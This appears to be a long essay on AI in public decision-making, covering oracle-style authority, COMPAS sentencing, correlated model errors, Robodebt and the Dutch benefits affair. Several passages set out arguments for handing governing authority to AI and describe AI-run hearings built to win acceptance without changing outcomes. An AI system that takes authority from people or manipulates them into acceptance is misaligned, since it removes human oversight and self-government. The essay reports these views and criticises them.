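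Researchers have tested some methods of drawing out people's values through conversation. In *What Are Human Values, and How Do We Align AI to Them?* (2024), Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman had a chatbot interview 500 Americans about how an AI system should respond to divisive questions, such as a request for advice about abortion. The chatbot drafted a short description of the value behind each person's answer, which the person could correct. Participants then compared values and judged whether someone who moved from one to another would have become wiser. The researchers combined these judgements into a map of which values participants considered wiser in which situations.

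About 89% of participants felt that the process represented them well. This shows that people liked the method, but they might also feel well represented by a value that the chatbot had suggested. The chatbot had plenty of opportunity to suggest values, since it interviewed participants and wrote the first draft.

In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023), Belinda Li and colleagues had a language model question people about tasks such as recommending articles, then tested how well it could predict their decisions. The answers were often more informative than instructions people had written unprompted. Participants also said the questions raised considerations they had not thought of, which suggests an AI interviewer can prompt some of the private reflection that Goodin and Niemeyer observed in their jurors.

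Revel and Pénigaud propose using such conversations on a much larger scale. Their "AI Reflectors" would invite many people to think through a question in their own words, and would then summarise what they agreed on, where they could not agree, and why. People could read the summary and reconsider their views. Revel and Pénigaud present this as a research agenda and warn against letting the summaries determine binding decisions.

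The researchers did not apply Dewey's test in either of the two trials with AI interviewers. They recorded what participants endorsed or chose around the time of the conversation, but did not ask them later whether they were still glad to live by it.

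## If a decision is correct, why must it also be justified to the people it binds?

Suppose AI systems overcame all these difficulties. A town could then own an oracle, a machine that always answers a public question with the best policy, with the facts right and everyone's values properly weighed. The council enters the flood plans, and the machine prints one word, "relocation". Sixty households must leave their homes. When one of them asks why, the council can truthfully say that the decision is correct, but it can give no further reason.

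If that reply is good enough, deliberation is only a means of finding good policies, and a town with a better means can do without it. Whether it is good enough depends partly on what the council claims. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three claims that political authorities typically make: that they are justified in issuing and enforcing orders, that their orders create duties, and that they have a right to rule. A stranger who drags people out of a flooding street may be justified in using force without having any right to govern the street. Similarly, the oracle's accuracy might justify enforcing an evacuation without giving anyone the right to use it to govern the town.

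### The case for obeying the oracle

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz developed the best-known account on which being right can be enough to give someone authority. His "normal justification thesis" holds that one person normally has authority over another if she would act better on the reasons she already has by following his directives than by deciding for herself. Hershovitz (2003), in *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority*, illustrates this with medicine. A patient who knows nothing about drugs has reason to take whichever one will help him most, and he is more likely to take it if he obeys his doctor. Even a doctor who is slightly better informed than the colleague treating him may do better to obey if he is too emotionally involved in his own illness to judge it well.

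Raz also holds that a legitimate directive replaces some of a person's own reasons instead of being one more thing to weigh. A simple calculation shows why this can make sense even if the oracle is imperfect. Suppose that on yes-or-no questions the oracle is right 95% of the time and a resident is right 70% of the time, and that their errors are independent. When they disagree, the chance that the resident is right is:

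> (0.05 × 0.7) / (0.05 × 0.7 + 0.95 × 0.3) = 0.11

If she followed her own view whenever she disagreed with the oracle, she would be wrong about nine times out of ten. Unless she can tell which disagreements she is right about, she should disregard her own view.

Other philosophers who judge political systems by their results reach a similar conclusion. Richard Arneson's *Defending the Purely Instrumental Account of Democratic Legitimacy* (2003) starts from the premise that a vote is a small share of power over other people. He argues that nobody has a basic right to such power, so the legitimate arrangement is whichever serves people best over time. Jason Brennan compares voters to jurors in *Against Democracy* (2016). A defendant convicted by jurors who ignored the evidence has a serious complaint, and Brennan thinks citizens have the same complaint against an electorate that decides important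 matters ignorantly. He argues for giving more power to people who know more.

The flood example makes the case for following the oracle hard to dismiss. If the council overrules the oracle and builds the wall, and the wall fails, 200 families lose their homes at night. They would take little comfort in knowing that the town had made its own decision.

In *The Perfect Politician*, Theodore Lechterman extends the argument to machines. He imagines an "algocrat" that has read everything ever digitised and governs by its own judgement of justice and the common good. It has access to citizens' preferences but decides for itself when they should count. He concludes that once engineers have dealt with bias, hacking and manipulation, anyone who values democracy only for its results must consider it a moral obligation to hand decisions to such a machine.

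### What Raz's test leaves open

*Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability* (Placani 2021) examines two further conditions in Raz's account, and the oracle has trouble meeting both. One is that people must be able to form a reliable belief that the authority is legitimate. They can form that belief about a forecaster from its Brier scores, but no later event will show whether "relocation is best" was true. The residents will learn whether the river flooded, but they will still disagree about how many planned moves are as bad as one flight from a flood. They could test the oracle on easy moral cases where everyone agrees, which would give them some evidence about the hard ones, though much weaker evidence than a forecasting record. The thought experiment assumes the residents know they can rely on the oracle's moral judgments, which they would find very difficult to know.

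Raz also limits authority to matters on which acting well is more important than deciding for oneself. Placani's example is a yacht club that bans inflatable toys from its marina. A member who doesn't care about inflatable toys loses nothing by obeying. But few people would think themselves bound to marry whomever an oracle picked, even if it picked well. It is unclear whether a town's flood policy is more like the toy ban or the choice of a spouse. Placani argues that a person may have no way to compare the value of acting better with the value of deciding for herself, in which case she can't apply Raz's test.

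Hershovitz thinks politics differs from medicine because citizens care how their government makes decisions. A patient has no reason to care whether her doctor read the research or asked a colleague, as long as the treatment is right, but citizens object to decisions made behind closed doors even when the decisions are good. One reason he gives is that governments shape so much of people's lives that having a say in government is part of running one's own life. Another is that nobody is generally better placed than others to discover moral truths. He adds that Raz's theory assumes a division between rulers and subjects, whereas citizens of a democracy may be binding themselves, as a couple does when deciding together where to live.

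This shows that results are not all that matters, but they may still sometimes matter most. The oracle would disprove the claim that there are no moral experts. The comparison with a couple is also weakest for the people who are outvoted, who need it most. If 4,000 residents vote for relocation and 3,000 against, a family on the losing side has not decided for itself in any ordinary sense. Hershovitz calls this the problem of losers and leaves it open. A follower of Raz could agree that self-government is valuable and still hold that a town should give some of it up to avoid a disaster.

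### Reasons that people could accept

Deliberative democrats have a reply that doesn't depend on comparing values in this way. Joshua Cohen's *Deliberation and Democratic Legitimacy* (1989) and Jürgen Habermas's *Between Facts and Norms* (1992) defend versions of it. Applied to the oracle, the argument runs roughly like this:

- Laws force people to comply, including people who disagree with them.
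- Because people are free and equal, forcing them is rightful only if they could accept the law in a free exchange of reasons.
- A machine that prints "relocation" gives them no reasons to accept or reject.
- Its answer therefore does not bind them.

The difficulty is that the test requires only that people reasoning freely could accept the reasons for a policy. If relocation is the best policy, there are presumably good reasons for it that they could accept. The policy would then pass without any discussion, and an accurate prediction of people's agreement might seem as good as the agreement itself. To rule this out, deliberative democrats need a further premise. They might say that only a real discussion can show what people could accept, or that taking part in the discussion is part of what makes a law legitimate. Habermas is closer to requiring real discussion, since he denies that anyone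 can work out alone what everybody affected would accept. Cohen describes an ideal deliberation that real institutions should mirror, which leaves more room to argue about how much actual discussion they need.

The oracle's owners could also have it print its reasons. That would address the complaint about its one-word answer without requiring anyone to deliberate, so the argument as it stands supports giving reasons more clearly than it supports deliberation.

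Another problem is that reasonable people may never accept the same reasons. Residents who disagree about how bad it is to be displaced by a flood may still disagree after a free discussion. If a plan must be acceptable to all of them on its merits, perhaps no plan is legitimate. Deliberative democrats usually respond that the losers can accept how the town decided, because they had a chance to argue, the others took their arguments seriously, and then everyone voted. This response does require actual deliberation, since people can't take an objection seriously without hearing it. But it drops the requirement that everyone be able to accept the policy itself.

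### Expertise, equality and deference

In *Democratic Authority* (2008), David Estlund grants that some people may know better than others what a government should do, but denies that this gives them authority over anyone else. A brilliant accountant has no right to take over her neighbour's household budget. For Estlund, authority needs a justification that every reasonable point of view could accept, and reasonable people will disagree about who the political experts are. He argues that democracy can meet this requirement because it doesn't depend on anyone's disputed claim to expertise and, with public discussion, does better than choosing laws at random.

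Estlund's objection depends heavily on who counts as reasonable. If the oracle had been right about thousands of public forecasts, rejecting its next one might be no more reasonable than rejecting the output of a calculator. The objection would still apply to its judgements of value, where it could have no such record. The oracle's defenders could also use Estlund's own view that a person can come under someone's authority without consenting, if it would be wrong to refuse. His example is a flight attendant who directs passengers in helping the injured after a plane crash. The same reasoning seems to cover an order to evacuate before tonight's flood, but not a plan to relocate streets over the next two years, which leaves plenty of time for discussion.

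Estlund requires a justification that people could accept, whether or not they have discussed it. In his account, deliberation matters mainly because it helps a democracy decide better than chance. An elected council that freely chose to follow the oracle every time might therefore satisfy him.

Thomas Christiano argues in *The Constitution of Equality* (2008) that a society can treat people as equals in a way they can all see only by giving each of them an equal say. He reasons that people's interests matter equally, but people disagree about what those interests are, and everyone tends to see the common good in a way that suits them. If a few decide for the rest, the rest therefore have good grounds to suspect that their interests count for less.

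Christiano's argument works well against rule by an educated elite. Lechterman doubts that it works against a machine, which would not live among citizens as their superior or collect privileges from them. Residents ruled by a machine would all be equally powerless, so the argument needs the further premise that equality requires sharing power. In practice the objection is easier to answer, because the company that trained the machine and the officials who write its questions would have far more influence than other residents. But even then the argument mainly supports equal votes and a fair chance to be heard, which a town could provide with much less discussion than deliberative democrats want.

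Cristina Lafont comes closest to showing that correct decisions need continuing public debate. In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), she argues against blind deference, which means obeying decisions one can neither examine nor influence. She thinks citizens should be able to endorse the laws they live under as at least reasonable. Deferring to better-informed people may improve the laws, but it does nothing to convince the citizens who must obey them. Lafont applies this objection even to citizens' assemblies with the power to make binding decisions, because everyone else would have to trust the members' judgment, however much the members had learned.

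People often defer to doctors and elected representatives, and this seems harmless because they can ask for an explanation and find someone else if they don't like it. Lafont's argument therefore depends on how much control citizens keep. If the oracle published its reasons, and voters could remove a council that failed to defend those reasons, it would be misleading to call the town's deference blind. Her argument requires people to actually give reasons in public and answer objections, but not to meet before every decision.

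Some philosophers add that even perfectly just laws would alienate people who had no part in making them. Lechterman thinks it is unclear how much this matters, since many people might accept some alienation if it meant much less injustice.

All these objections are strongest against the machine that prints one word and must be obeyed, and much weaker against one that gives its reasons to an elected council free to reject them. Anyone who objects to the second arrangement must either think that taking part in decisions is valuable in itself or doubt that the council would ever reject the machine's reasons.

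### The duty to give reasons in courts and agencies

American law distinguishes between the reasons officials gave and the reasons they could have given. Since the Supreme Court's decision in *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), courts have judged a federal agency's decision by the reasons the agency itself gave. Government lawyers can't defend it with a better argument they thought of later. In 2019 the Court ruled that the Commerce Department couldn't add a citizenship question to the census based on the explanation it had given. The majority accepted that the department had the power to ask the question, but concluded that its official reason was contrived.

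An AI recommendation is harder to justify when officials don't know the reasons behind it. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin had to decide whether a judge could consider a risk score calculated by a secret method. Prosecutors said that Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied this and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His pre-sentence report included scores from COMPAS, a program that compares a defendant with groups of past offenders and rates the risk of reoffending from one to ten. He scored high on all three scales.

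The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's record under supervision and the risk scores. He sentenced Loomis to six years of confinement followed by five years of supervision. Northpointe, which made COMPAS, would not reveal how the program weighed the factors because it considered the method a trade secret. Loomis argued that he could not challenge a score without knowing how the program had produced it.

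The court rejected his appeal. It reasoned that he had seen the same scores as the judge and could check the report's 21 questions and answers about his criminal history, such as the entry that put his previous arrests at twelve. He could also argue that other facts showed the scores to be wrong. These safeguards help against false data but do little against bad weights. According to the state corrections department's own guidance, someone who is young and unemployed, was first arrested early and has failed under supervision will get a medium or high score for violence even if he has never been violent. A defendant who was unemployed because his factory had closed wouldn't know that this was worth explaining unless he knew how much his unemployment counted.

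The court barred judges from using the scores to determine whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is, and from treating a score as the deciding factor in whether a person can live safely under supervision. Judges must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence. Pre-sentence reports must include warnings to judges that the method is secret, that the scores describe groups and not individuals, and that some studies have raised questions about whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk.

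These rules ensure that a sentence has a justification apart from the score, but they can't show whether the score influenced the judge. The judge in Loomis's case later said that the sentence would have been exactly the same without the score. That may be true, but nobody can check it, and courts don't accept such after-the-fact explanations from agencies. The restrictions also conflict with the uses the court approved. The court let judges use scores to divert low-risk offenders from prison, and it is hard to see how a score could do that without helping to determine who goes there.

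Two justices who agreed with the result wrote separately about this problem. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack insisted that judges may consider COMPAS but not rely on it. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wanted judges to explain the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record. She noted that the court had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how COMPAS worked and received few answers. The court had also turned down Northpointe's request to submit a brief on the subject.

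Even a perfectly accurate risk score would not have been enough to determine Loomis's sentence. The opinion lists deterrence, rehabilitation, retribution and protecting the public from dangerous people as purposes of sentencing. The risk of reoffending is relevant to some of these, but not to how much punishment a person deserves. Someone has to decide how much each purpose should count, and Loomis had a claim to hear the reasons for that decision from a judge whom a higher court could correct.

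### What makes people regard a decision as legitimate

Whether people believe a decision is legitimate is a separate question, which researchers can study with surveys and experiments. Lechterman cites a 2021 survey by IE University in which 51% of Europeans supported replacing at least some politicians with AI. Support was 31% in Britain, 40% in the United States and above 75% in China. The answers may reflect people's opinion of politicians as much as their trust in machines, and the survey didn't specify which politicians would be replaced or what the AI would do.

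People have been more cautious in experiments that describe specific arrangements. In *Artificial Intelligence for Political Decision-Making in the European Union* (2020), Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich asked 572 people about European Union decisions made by politicians, by an AI system, or by both together. Respondents saw decisions by politicians alone as the most open to citizens' influence. They rated the mixed arrangement about as highly as politicians alone on the quality of the process and its results, but tended to see decisions by AI alone as illegitimate. Many institutions that take AI advice will look like the mixed arrangement, at least from outside. But the respondents were judging a description and had nothing to lose from the decision.

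*Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance* (2019), by Peter Esaiasson and colleagues, reports a series of experiments with imagined and real decisions. Fair procedures made people somewhat more willing to accept a decision, but whether they liked the outcome mattered far more. So a council that gives sixty households a good hearing probably won't reconcile them to losing their homes.

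People value being heard, even when speaking can't change the decision. For *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice* (1990), Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley gave 179 students a task with a performance target. Some could comment before the experimenter set the target, some only afterwards, and some not at all. Those who spoke beforehand thought the procedure fairest, but those who spoke too late to change the target still thought it fairer than those who never spoke did.

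This is good evidence that people want more from a hearing than influence over the result. It also shows how much perceived legitimacy can differ from actual legitimacy. A council could raise its approval by holding hearings after secretly making its decision, and an AI system designed to win the losers' acceptance could raise approval in the same way among thousands of people at once. On Lafont's view, such hearings would be worthless because the residents' objections could not change anything.

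A government can also lose support by asking for advice and then rejecting it. In *Can the Use of Minipublics Backfire?* (2023), Lisa van Dijk and Jonas Lefevere gave about 3,100 Belgians different accounts of a political decision. Some read that the government had consulted a mini-public, a group of citizens chosen by lot to deliberate. Compared with an ordinary decision by representatives, political support was higher when the government adopted all the group's recommendations and lower when it adopted none. A government may still have good reasons to reject a mini-public's advice, such as harm to people elsewhere that the group overlooked. The lost support would not make that decision illegitimate, but it gives the government a practical reason to explain it.

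### The dispute of November 2026

AI companies began to argue publicly about the oracle in November 2026. Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, an Axios article, that some employees of Anthropic, the developer of Claude, had come to believe that humanity will hand authority to superintelligent systems and in many cases should. According to Mills, their reasoning resembles a common argument that once self-driving cars are demonstrably better than people at preventing deaths, refusing to hand over control looks irrational or even unethical. People who reason this way apply Raz's test but give little attention to his condition about deciding for oneself.

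Anthropic's official position is different. A spokesperson told Mills that chief executive Dario Amodei had often argued for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept "a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, said he wanted people to have agency over the future. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he called a gradual handover a "terrible idea".

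Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* that he also called letting AI govern "a terrible idea". He distinguished this from letting AI complete a task such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software, on which he said his view was mixed. He accepted that society may need to limit how autonomously AI builds its successors, and to slow some uses while people adapt to losing jobs. According to Castro, he compared government by AI to autocracy, which would not be justified even if it were more efficient. Like Hershovitz and unlike Arneson, he thinks good results can't make up for the loss of self-government.

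The companies' stated positions are therefore close. Amodei accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control while building much the same products. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, sees a different, unspoken agreement. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes him as saying that people in the industry expect AI to take increasing control of institutions because they think it inevitable rather than good. Ball urged his audience to reject that view, and published the lecture as his own opinion, not OpenAI's.

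Amodei's distinction between completing tasks and governing is useful, but it doesn't settle the cases in between. Designing a drug is a task. It gives nobody an order, and elected officials can still decide who may sell the drug. Estimating the chance that a flood wall will fail is also a task, but choosing who must move is governing. If the council never rejected the recommendations it received, making them would be very close to governing. In Loomis's case, COMPAS only completed a task, but the judge still cited its scores when he ruled out probation.

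Some of Amodei's earlier remarks fall in this middle ground. Mills reports that in February Amodei favoured letting AI take over decisions in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". Amodei had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they decided worse. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that his reply did not address his previous remarks. A self-driving car that brakes for a child easily fits the February remark. A flood-defence plan is also life-critical, but it requires someone to decide which households should give up their homes to make others safer.

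## How are mistakes found when the forecast or the goal is wrong?

People and machines will both get some of these decisions wrong. Forecasters have an unusually good way to find their mistakes, because a forecast with a probability and a deadline is hard to reinterpret afterwards. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked three older AI models for probabilities on 568 questions that Metaculus had already resolved. All three overestimated the chance that events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. Anyone who knows this can adjust the models' next forecasts.

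Most committee discussion leaves no record of forecasts that can be checked. A council member who warns of "a real risk" of flooding can claim to have been right whether or not the town floods. Romer and Romer could test the forecasts of the Fed's policymakers only because the policymakers had written them down as numbers. A council could ask its members to do the same.

### What a good score can hide

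A score compares a forecast with an outcome that someone chose and recorded, and people can choose the wrong outcome. If a town asks only whether the river will rise above its flood wall, it may get accurate forecasts and still flood through the drains.

Another problem is that the more weight a social indicator carries in decisions, the more people will corrupt it, as the psychologist Donald Campbell argued in the 1970s. Goodhart's law makes a similar point. In Atlanta, where school staff were under heavy pressure to raise test scores, state investigators concluded in 2011 that staff at 44 of the 56 schools they examined had cheated on the 2009 tests. Some teachers had corrected their pupils' answers. A forecaster might have predicted the scores very accurately, because they really did go up.

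If nobody records a harm, no forecast about it will count as wrong. The council may know how many households it moved but not how many of them stopped seeing a doctor because the new bus route was too long.

Some forecasts also can't be scored because the event is too rare or too distant. Suppose a forecaster puts the yearly chance of a breach at 1% when it is really 2%. The town still has a 0.98³⁰, or about 55%, chance of going thirty years without a breach, so the mistake may never show. Researchers can learn faster by pooling data on many similar walls, but they have little to pool for a one-off decision. They also can't score a forecast about an option the institution turned down, as with futarchy's refunded bets. And when people act on a forecast, they may change the event it predicted.

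### Five reviewers and one model

*The Epistemology of Democracy* (Anderson, 2006) compares three accounts of how democracies find good answers. The oldest is Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785, which applies to votes between two options, one of which is correct. If each voter is right more often than not, and their errors are independent, a majority is more likely to be right than a single voter, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows.

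Suppose five reviewers check whether a flood wall is safe, and each is right 80% of the time. The chance that a majority is right is the sum of the chances that exactly three, exactly four and all five are right:

> 10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ = 0.2048 + 0.4096 + 0.3277 = 94.2%

If all five reviewers always follow the same AI model, which is right 90% of the time, the group's accuracy falls to 90%, even though each reviewer has become more accurate.

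Copying the model also removes the warning that a dissenting vote provides. In more than 99% of the wrong decisions made by five independent reviewers, at least one reviewer has voted the other way, so someone has a reason to reopen the question. When all five copy the model, every wrong decision is unanimous. Dissent is only a weak warning, because two-thirds of the independent group's decisions would have at least one dissenter, and only about 9% of those would be wrong.

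Following the model is still better if each reviewer is right less than about 75% of the time, because a majority of five such reviewers is right less than 90% of the time. It is also better if the reviewers' errors overlap enough. Suppose that in some cases the same report sways all five, so that they vote as one person with 80% accuracy, and that they judge independently in the rest. The group's accuracy falls below 90% once the shared cases exceed about 30% of the total. Both comparisons assume that the model's 90% accuracy comes from cases like the one at hand.

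The council can do better than either method by having the reviewers vote before they see the model's answer. If their errors are independent of the model's, its answer gives odds of 9 to 1 and each reviewer's vote gives odds of 4 to 1. A 3–2 vote against the model gives odds of only 4 to 1, so the council should still follow the model. A 4–1 vote against it gives odds of 64 to 1, so the council should overrule it. With this rule, the council is right 96.8% of the time.

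Independence is hard to achieve, even among people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains that a secret ballot stops voters from influencing each other but doesn't make their errors independent, because they may have read the same misleading evidence or learned the same flawed method. Applying the theorem literally to a whole town gives absurd results. If 7,000 residents were each independently right 51% of the time and voted 4,000 to 3,000, the odds that the majority was right would be more than 100 million billion to one, and the only sensible response for the losers would be to admit their mistake.

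### How often AI models make the same mistakes

An institution might consult several AI models to get independent advice. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Some overlap is expected because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. But more accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies, so using better models may not make the advice more independent.

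Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much this matters to a panel. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between two models' errors, r, was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent voters:

> n / (1 + (n − 1) × r) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) = 2.2

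The panel of nine models was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member was right 71.8% of the time. If the models' errors had been independent, the panel would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. An answer counted as wrong if it disagreed with most of the 100 people who had judged the same sentences, so some of these errors may be differences of interpretation. But the models' errors overlapped about as much on another test that had settled answers.

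People share errors too. Kohli estimates that panels of ten people would be worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes on the same task. Even a small overlap in errors limits how much adding more voters can help. *Odds Law* (2026) calculates that with a correlation of 0.1, a thousand voters are worth about ten independent ones.

In Spiro's study, the three models' forecasting errors had an average correlation of 0.77. This is partly due to how Spiro measured error, since an event nobody could have foreseen makes every forecaster miss in the same direction. But some of the shared misses were probably avoidable, because the human crowd on Metaculus did better than the best model, with a Brier score of 0.084 against 0.161. The crowd did, however, have the advantage of being able to update its forecasts as news came in.

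Ali (2026) reports more encouraging results in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*. Ali looked for sets of questions that 24 models tended to get right or wrong together, which might suggest shared gaps in knowledge. Apart from general skill, the strongest pattern was a preference for certain answer letters, and it came mainly from one small model. This is a good reason to be careful with multiple-choice tests, but it can't explain the overlap in Spiro's forecasts, which had no answer letters.

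Voting can also help when errors overlap only partly. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) used three methods, all running on the same AI model, to identify members of the public in recordings of council meetings. The majority vote was right 87.7% of the time, more often than any method alone. Between 24% and 30% of each method's errors were unique to it.

It may be possible to choose models that make different mistakes. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) compared the writing of 38 models by compressing pairs of their answers, since two texts that share more patterns fit into a smaller file together. On unrelated tests, after allowing for chance, the pairs of models that wrote most differently shared about half as many wrong answers as the pairs that wrote most alike. The study did not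 test whether a panel of models that write differently would make better decisions.

### Does diversity beat ability?

The jury theorem takes the options as given. The second account Anderson considers is about finding better ones, and comes from Lu Hong and Scott Page's *Groups of Diverse Problem Solvers Can Outperform Groups of High-Ability Problem Solvers* (2004).

Suppose three flood plans are worth 100, 80 and 60. An engineer can turn the worst plan into the best one but sees no way to improve the middle one. Starting from each plan in turn, she ends up with 100, 80 and 100, an average of about 93. A farmer can turn the middle plan into the best one but can't improve the worst, so he averages about 87. Two engineers who think alike still average about 93. The engineer and the farmer together always reach 100, although the farmer is the weaker problem-solver.

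Hong and Page found in simulations that groups chosen at random usually beat groups of the best individual solvers, who tended to think alike and get stuck in the same places. They also proved a theorem to this effect.

The mathematician Abigail Thompson objected in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014) that the theorem is close to trivial. The theorem assumes that somebody in the population can improve any plan that falls short of the best. A large enough random group will include all the people it needs, while the "best" group consists of copies of one solver who sometimes gets stuck. Thompson also thought that random selection, rather than diversity, explained the simulation results, but the philosopher Daniel Singer replied in *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* (2019) that diversity does explain them.

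The engineer and the farmer show that the theorem describes something real, even though its proof is easy. But the theorem can't show how often real problems are like theirs. When Patrick Grim, Singer and colleagues changed the simulation in 2019 so that skill on one problem carried over better to similar ones, groups of the best solvers could win. The theorem also assumes that everyone recognises a better plan, which is unlikely when residents have different values.

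### Learning after the decision

Neither theorem covers what happens after the vote, which is why Anderson prefers the third account, Dewey's view of laws as experiments. Dewey compared citizens to people wearing shoes, who know best where the shoe pinches even if the shoemaker knows best how to fix it. An AI forecaster may be excellent at the shoemaker's task of working out how to fix a problem.

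Anderson therefore wants dissent to continue after a decision, since the losing side may be the first to notice a mistake. Her main example is community forestry in South Asia, where village groups made rules for using the forest and largely excluded women, who gathered much of the firewood and so knew which rules families could follow. In *Pure Epistemic Proceduralism*, Fabienne Peter similarly argues that theories which value democracy for reaching correct answers tend to treat lasting dissent as error, although it may shed light on questions that people do not yet understand well.

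In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), Karl Popper proposed that people should ask how to organise institutions so that bad rulers can't do too much damage, rather than who should rule. He valued democracy because it lets people remove a government without bloodshed, and he favoured small reforms because their mistakes are easier to see and undo. An institution that bases its policies on AI advice should likewise know how people would discover a bad policy and how quickly they could get rid of it, however good the forecaster is.

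### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme failed this test for more than four years. It was an automated system for recovering welfare payments from people the government believed it had overpaid. The payments depended on fortnightly earnings, but the tax office had only annual figures, so the system spread each person's annual income evenly over the year.

Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income. Averaging her annual income gives A$1,000 for every fortnight, so she appears to have hidden A$13,000 while on benefits. The annual figure is correct, but it doesn't show how much she earned in each fortnight, which determines what she owes.

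Between July 2015 and November 2019, the Robodebt scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. Several people took their own lives while the government was pursuing them for false debts.

The Law Society Journal reports that in November 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers advised the Department of Social Services that averaging did not comply with the law. The official inquiry found no evidence that anyone passed this advice on at the time to the Department of Human Services, which was developing the scheme. Recipients later challenged their debts, and members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal repeatedly ruled against averaging. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in July 2023, noted that public criticism was already heavy by the end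 of 2016, but the government continued the scheme for almost three more years.

The tribunal's rulings had little effect because each applied to only one person and was not public. If the government had appealed, the cases would have become public. Instead, the department "felt free to reject the reasoning" and kept averaging, as The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* reports. The manager of the department's appeals branch told the commission that she had not read one key ruling. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) quotes her explanation that nobody could read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year.

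An AI system could now read them all and report that the department kept losing on the same point. This would be an improvement, but officials who wanted to keep the scheme could have ignored the AI system's report too. Self-Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts* shows that the commission also found "dishonesty and collusion" to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis.

The scheme began to collapse in November 2019, when the government conceded Deanna Amato's Federal Court case and stopped raising debts from averaged income alone. Repayments and compensation have since reached A$2.4 billion, according to Reuters' *Australia agrees to record 309m payout to victims of illegal debt recovery* (2025).

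### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused about 26,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud between 2005 and 2019. From 2013 it used a self-learning risk model to choose which applications to check, and the model treated foreign nationality as a sign of risk. Parents who made a small paperwork mistake could have to repay a whole year's benefits, sometimes tens of thousands of euros.

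A more accurate model would have corrected only part of this. Even if it had identified every form with a mistake, without using nationality, the authority would still have ruined families over honest errors because the repayment rule was unjust.

Here too, objections came years before the remedy. In 2017 an internal legal adviser recommended compensation, and then in August the National Ombudsman criticised the authority's treatment of 232 families. But the country's highest administrative court kept upholding the all-or-nothing repayment rule until October 2019, so parents who went to court usually lost. A lawyer, two members of parliament and several journalists kept pursuing the affair and made it public. A parliamentary inquiry published *Unprecedented Injustice* in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month.

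### Who has to listen

In both countries, the people who exposed the mistake had suffered from it or represented those who had. They succeeded mainly through complaints, lawsuits and the press, and they would have succeeded sooner if officials had been required to answer them in public. The cases are therefore more direct evidence for a right to object and an official duty to respond than for citizens' meetings.

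An essay on AI and democracy from the Knight First Amendment Institute similarly argues that researchers have paid too much attention to temporary assemblies of randomly chosen citizens, and too little to lasting groups that form around a shared problem. Legal aid organisations fit this description. They kept bringing Robodebt cases for years, whereas a temporary assembly would have disbanded after a few weekends.

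The essay's best example is the American system for allocating donated kidneys, which David Robinson describes in *Voices in the Code* (2022). Doctors and scientists at first dominated the design of a new algorithm. One early proposal gave great weight to how many extra years each patient could expect to live with a transplant. Critics objected that this was unfair to older patients. Better survival forecasts could not have answered this objection, because the critics disagreed with the goal. Patients, donor families and doctors argued until they reached a compromise most could accept. Critics raised the objection before the algorithm went into use, but the argument took a decade, and patients who would have gained from the new rules waited under the old ones.

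## How well can AI predict what people want and what they would conclude after deliberating?

The argument over kidneys took ten years. If an AI system could have predicted at the start which compromise patients and doctors would accept, the new rules might have taken effect much sooner.

In the flood town, such a system might predict whether a particular resident prefers the wall, what share of the town prefers it, or what share would prefer it after a weekend of discussion. Success at one of these tasks doesn't guarantee success at the others. The system can be wrong about many residents and still get the town's share right if its mistakes cancel out. It can also get today's share right without being able to predict how a discussion would change it.

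### Predicting one person

A digital twin is an AI model that answers new questions as a particular person would. Researchers usually build one by putting a long record of the person's interviews or survey answers into the model's prompt and telling it to answer as that person. A persona agent works the same way but plays an invented person, described by age, sex, education and perhaps a short life story.

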